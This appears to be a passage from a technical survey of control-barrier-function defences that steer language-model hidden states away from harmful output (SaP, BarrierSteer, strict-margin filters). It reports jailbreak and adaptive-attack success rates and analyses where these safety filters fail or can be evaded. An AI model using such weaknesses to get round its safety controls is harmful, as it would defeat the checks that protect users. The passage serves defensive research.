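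This filter needs no approximate model of the dynamics, because the effect of adding a token is known exactly. If the text starts with h ≥ 0 and an allowed token always exists, h never becomes negative. The weak point is h, because the classifier learned from complete texts and may misjudge a fragment, as Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) point out in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*. The filter can also block a sentence that starts with criticism and ends with praise, so they added a version that judges several tokens at once.

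### Linear constraints on hidden states

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the constraint to hidden states. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), converts a hidden state into features f with one ReLU layer and bounds the safe region with flat faces, each defined by a linear constraint ξₖ − φₖ·f ≥ 0. SaP learns the faces from responses labelled safe or unsafe, using the hidden state at the last token. During generation, it checks the constraints at every token, and if one fails, it takes gradient steps towards a nearby hidden state that satisfies them all.

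Chen and colleagues measured how often nine kinds of attack (prompts written to obtain harmful answers) succeeded. The average rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. But under many attacks the corrected Ministral model wrote incoherent text, which is harmless and so lowers the attack success rate as much as a refusal does.

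They also replaced the flat faces with an ordinary neural classifier of the same size. On Llama 2, the neural classifier labelled 97.3 per cent of test responses correctly, compared with 91.2 per cent for the flat faces, but it was a weaker defence. One possible reason is that steering follows the classifier's gradient, which can be wrong even where its classifications are right.

### How BarrierSteer corrects a token

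Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, allow curved boundaries and replace the gradient steps with a formula. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. **Labels.** The model answers 320 harmful requests, each in versions produced by nine attack methods. A separate language model classifies each complete response as safe or unsafe, and the hidden state of every token in the response, taken from layer 20, inherits that label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model.
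2. **Training.** Four smooth networks h₁ to h₄ learn from these states. A safe state x adds Σ max(0, −hₖ(x)) to the loss, so it should satisfy all four constraints. An unsafe state adds max(0, minₖ hₖ(x) + ε), so it should violate at least one by ε. Unlike the usual neural CBF loss, this one has no term for the derivative condition.
3. **Joining.** A smooth minimum combines the four constraints into one: H = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κhₖ). H is never above the smallest hₖ and at most ln(4)/κ below it, which is 0.014 for κ = 100.
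4. **Correction.** If any hₖ is negative at the new hidden state xₜ, the method treats v = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ as a velocity. It finds the closest velocity u that satisfies ⟨∇H(xₜ), u⟩ ≥ −αH(xₜ) and replaces xₜ with xₜ₋₁ + u.

Suppose the state is a single number, H(x) = x and α = 0.1. If the state moves from 0.5 to −0.3, u must be at least 0.03, so the corrected state is 0.53. If the state is already outside and stays at −0.5, the correction moves it only to −0.45. In the theory, a violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its size with each token, so halving it can take 7 tokens with α = 0.1 and 69 with α = 0.01.

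A standard CBF filter also slows a state's approach to the boundary from inside the safe set, whereas BarrierSteer acts only after the state has crossed it. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) had already criticised earlier control-based methods, including SaP and the text-level filter, for either intervening reactively or using restricted descriptions of the state.

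### Attack rates and usefulness

Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests kept out of training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Fixed" is the average over the nine attack methods used in training, and "adaptive" is a further attack that optimises against the defended model. Circuit Breaker retrains part of the model, and directional ablation removes one fixed direction from the hidden states.

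| Model and attack | No defence | Circuit Breaker | Directional ablation | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed | 19.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adaptive | 70.0 | 56.0 | 32.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B, fixed | 51.2 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive | 74.0 | 66.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, fixed | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
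| Llama 2 7B, adaptive | 72.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fixed | 23.9 | 23.9 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, adaptive | 62.0 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

SaP does much worse on Ministral in Tran and colleagues' test than in the original SaP paper. They attribute such differences to their test being stricter, since none of its requests appear in the training data.

BarrierSteer reduced the models' usefulness only slightly in most cases. MMLU scores changed by less than 0.1 points on three models and fell by 1.7 on Ministral. The models' refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 0.6 to 4 points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Qwen2-1.5B's score fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. SaP caused almost the same drop, and making the correction ten times weaker did not restore the score.

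The adaptive attack's success rate depends heavily on the strength α. The paper's main text gives α = 0.01 for the whole comparison, but the detailed results show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama are for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the attack succeeded against Gemma 73 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 1 reduced the attack's success rate to 2.7 per cent, but the model refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

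There is a good case for the method as an empirical defence. It does not change the model's weights, and it adds 2.4 milliseconds to each corrected token, compared with 191 for SaP. Detection alone also does not explain the gain. When Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier on Gemma only to decide when to apply directional ablation, the fixed attacks still succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time.

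No attack on Gemma succeeded on any of the 80 requests, but if those requests were chosen independently, the true share on which an attack would succeed could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same classifier labelled the training data and graded the answers, so a harmful answer that it tends to miss could get past both the barrier and the test. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and Tran and colleagues do not consider the method ready for production.

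### Joining fourteen barriers

In a second experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and combined them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without a defence, 22.8 per cent of answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 per cent.

The joined version used κ = 0.01, at which the smooth minimum can be as much as ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below the true minimum. If the networks' outputs are within a few units of zero, H is about −264 everywhere, even at states that satisfy all 14 constraints. As soon as one constraint fails, the method corrects for a violation of about 264, in roughly the average direction of all 14 slopes. With κ = 50, H is within 0.06 of the true minimum, and the harmful rate was 7.6 per cent, higher than the average for a single barrier.

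The low rate therefore probably comes from a strong general push, not from enforcing 14 boundaries precisely. Tran and colleagues report no usefulness scores for this experiment, which used α = 1, the setting that badly damaged the same model in the first experiment.

### What the guarantee assumes

Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local model of the dynamics, the correction keeps a state inside the set H ≥ 0 or shrinks its violation exponentially. They claim safety only if the learned barriers capture the intended property. They also state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee and that a single correction may not return a state to the safe set.

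If a response of 200 tokens turns harmful at token 50, the first 49 states are labeled "unsafe" although the text up to that point is harmless. These labels can be defended as predictions. When the model always picks its most likely token, the text so far determines the rest, so the label records whether the undefended model's response will turn harmful. The same idea appears in work by So and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the worst violation under a given policy. But steering changes the continuation, and the old label may then be wrong. The edge of the learned set also marks where a harmful answer becomes predictable, which can happen before the text itself is harmful.

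Training requires only hₖ ≥ 0 on safe states, and the correction starts only when hₖ falls below zero, so a state just inside the boundary has no protection against an error in h. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a function that goes to infinity at h = ε, inside the safe set. If the filter uses a smooth approximation of the original classifier and the two never differ by more than η, the margin under the original classifier is at least ε − η, so ε must exceed η. The margin does not cover the original classifier's own mistakes, because η bounds only the difference between the two classifiers.

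Singh and colleagues compared this filter with a CBF filter on a toy model with two tokens, using ε = 0.1, and make no claims about deployed models. Over 150 runs, the median of the lowest h reached was 0.080 with the CBF filter and 0.340 with the new filter. h never crossed zero, though 1.3 per cent of runs with the new filter violated the margin, possibly because of the time steps. Under a worst-case disturbance of size 0.1, h crossed zero in 55 per cent of runs with the CBF filter and 18 per cent with the new filter. The typical size of the correction was 0.43 with the CBF filter and 24.2 with the new filter.

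BarrierSteer assumes the dynamics ẋ = u, with no limit on u. Every smooth function then satisfies the CBF inequality wherever its gradient is not zero, because a large enough u can raise its value as fast as needed. This includes a classifier trained on random labels. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) proves a related result, that any function meeting mild assumptions is a CBF in a continuous-time model where the controller changes only the first token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes this result as holding for a toxicity classifier and almost every choice of the model's weights. The CBF property is therefore nearly automatic here, unlike in the braking-car example, where it was hard to achieve and was evidence of safety. Whether the set has anything to do with harm depends only on the classifier.

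The theory also treats the change from one token to the next as a small, smooth movement. Suppose the state is one number and the unsafe states lie between −1 and 1, so that h = x² − 1. If the state jumps from −1.5 to 0.5, it lands in the unsafe interval, where h = −0.75. The slope there is 1 and the step is +2, so h appears to rise at a rate of 2. The inequality holds for any α up to 2.6, so the formula makes no correction. A single linear constraint does not have this problem if the previous state was safe, because a step that crosses a flat boundary into the unsafe region always lowers h. Tran and colleagues do not report how often a curved boundary causes unsafe states to go uncorrected.

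For a car or a drone, a program can compare the learned safe set with obstacles, equations of motion or a safe set computed on a grid. Harmful text has no such reference boundary, only examples that people or other models have labelled. Even a verifier that could handle thousands of variables would have no unsafe set to check the learned set against. It could prove that states stay where h ≥ 0, but not that the resulting text is harmless. Tran and colleagues add that later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the barrier accepts.

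### Accuracy near the learned boundary

Without a reference boundary, researchers can still measure how often the classifier agrees with labels close to h = 0. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, tested constraints like SaP's on 14 categories of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, two flat faces were enough for 12 of the categories, and accuracy was about 95 to 99 per cent. On the older Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy for misinformation was only 69 to 73 per cent, depending on how training started.

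These figures are averages over whole test sets. If 8 per cent of the test states lay close to the boundary and the classifier got half of them wrong, its overall accuracy could still be 96 per cent. A more informative test would group held-out states by their value of h and give the error rate for the group nearest zero. It would also use labels for the text up to each token instead of for the whole response.

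Engineers could also use such a test to calibrate a margin, as they do with simulated failures. The resulting bound would apply only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker could look for others.
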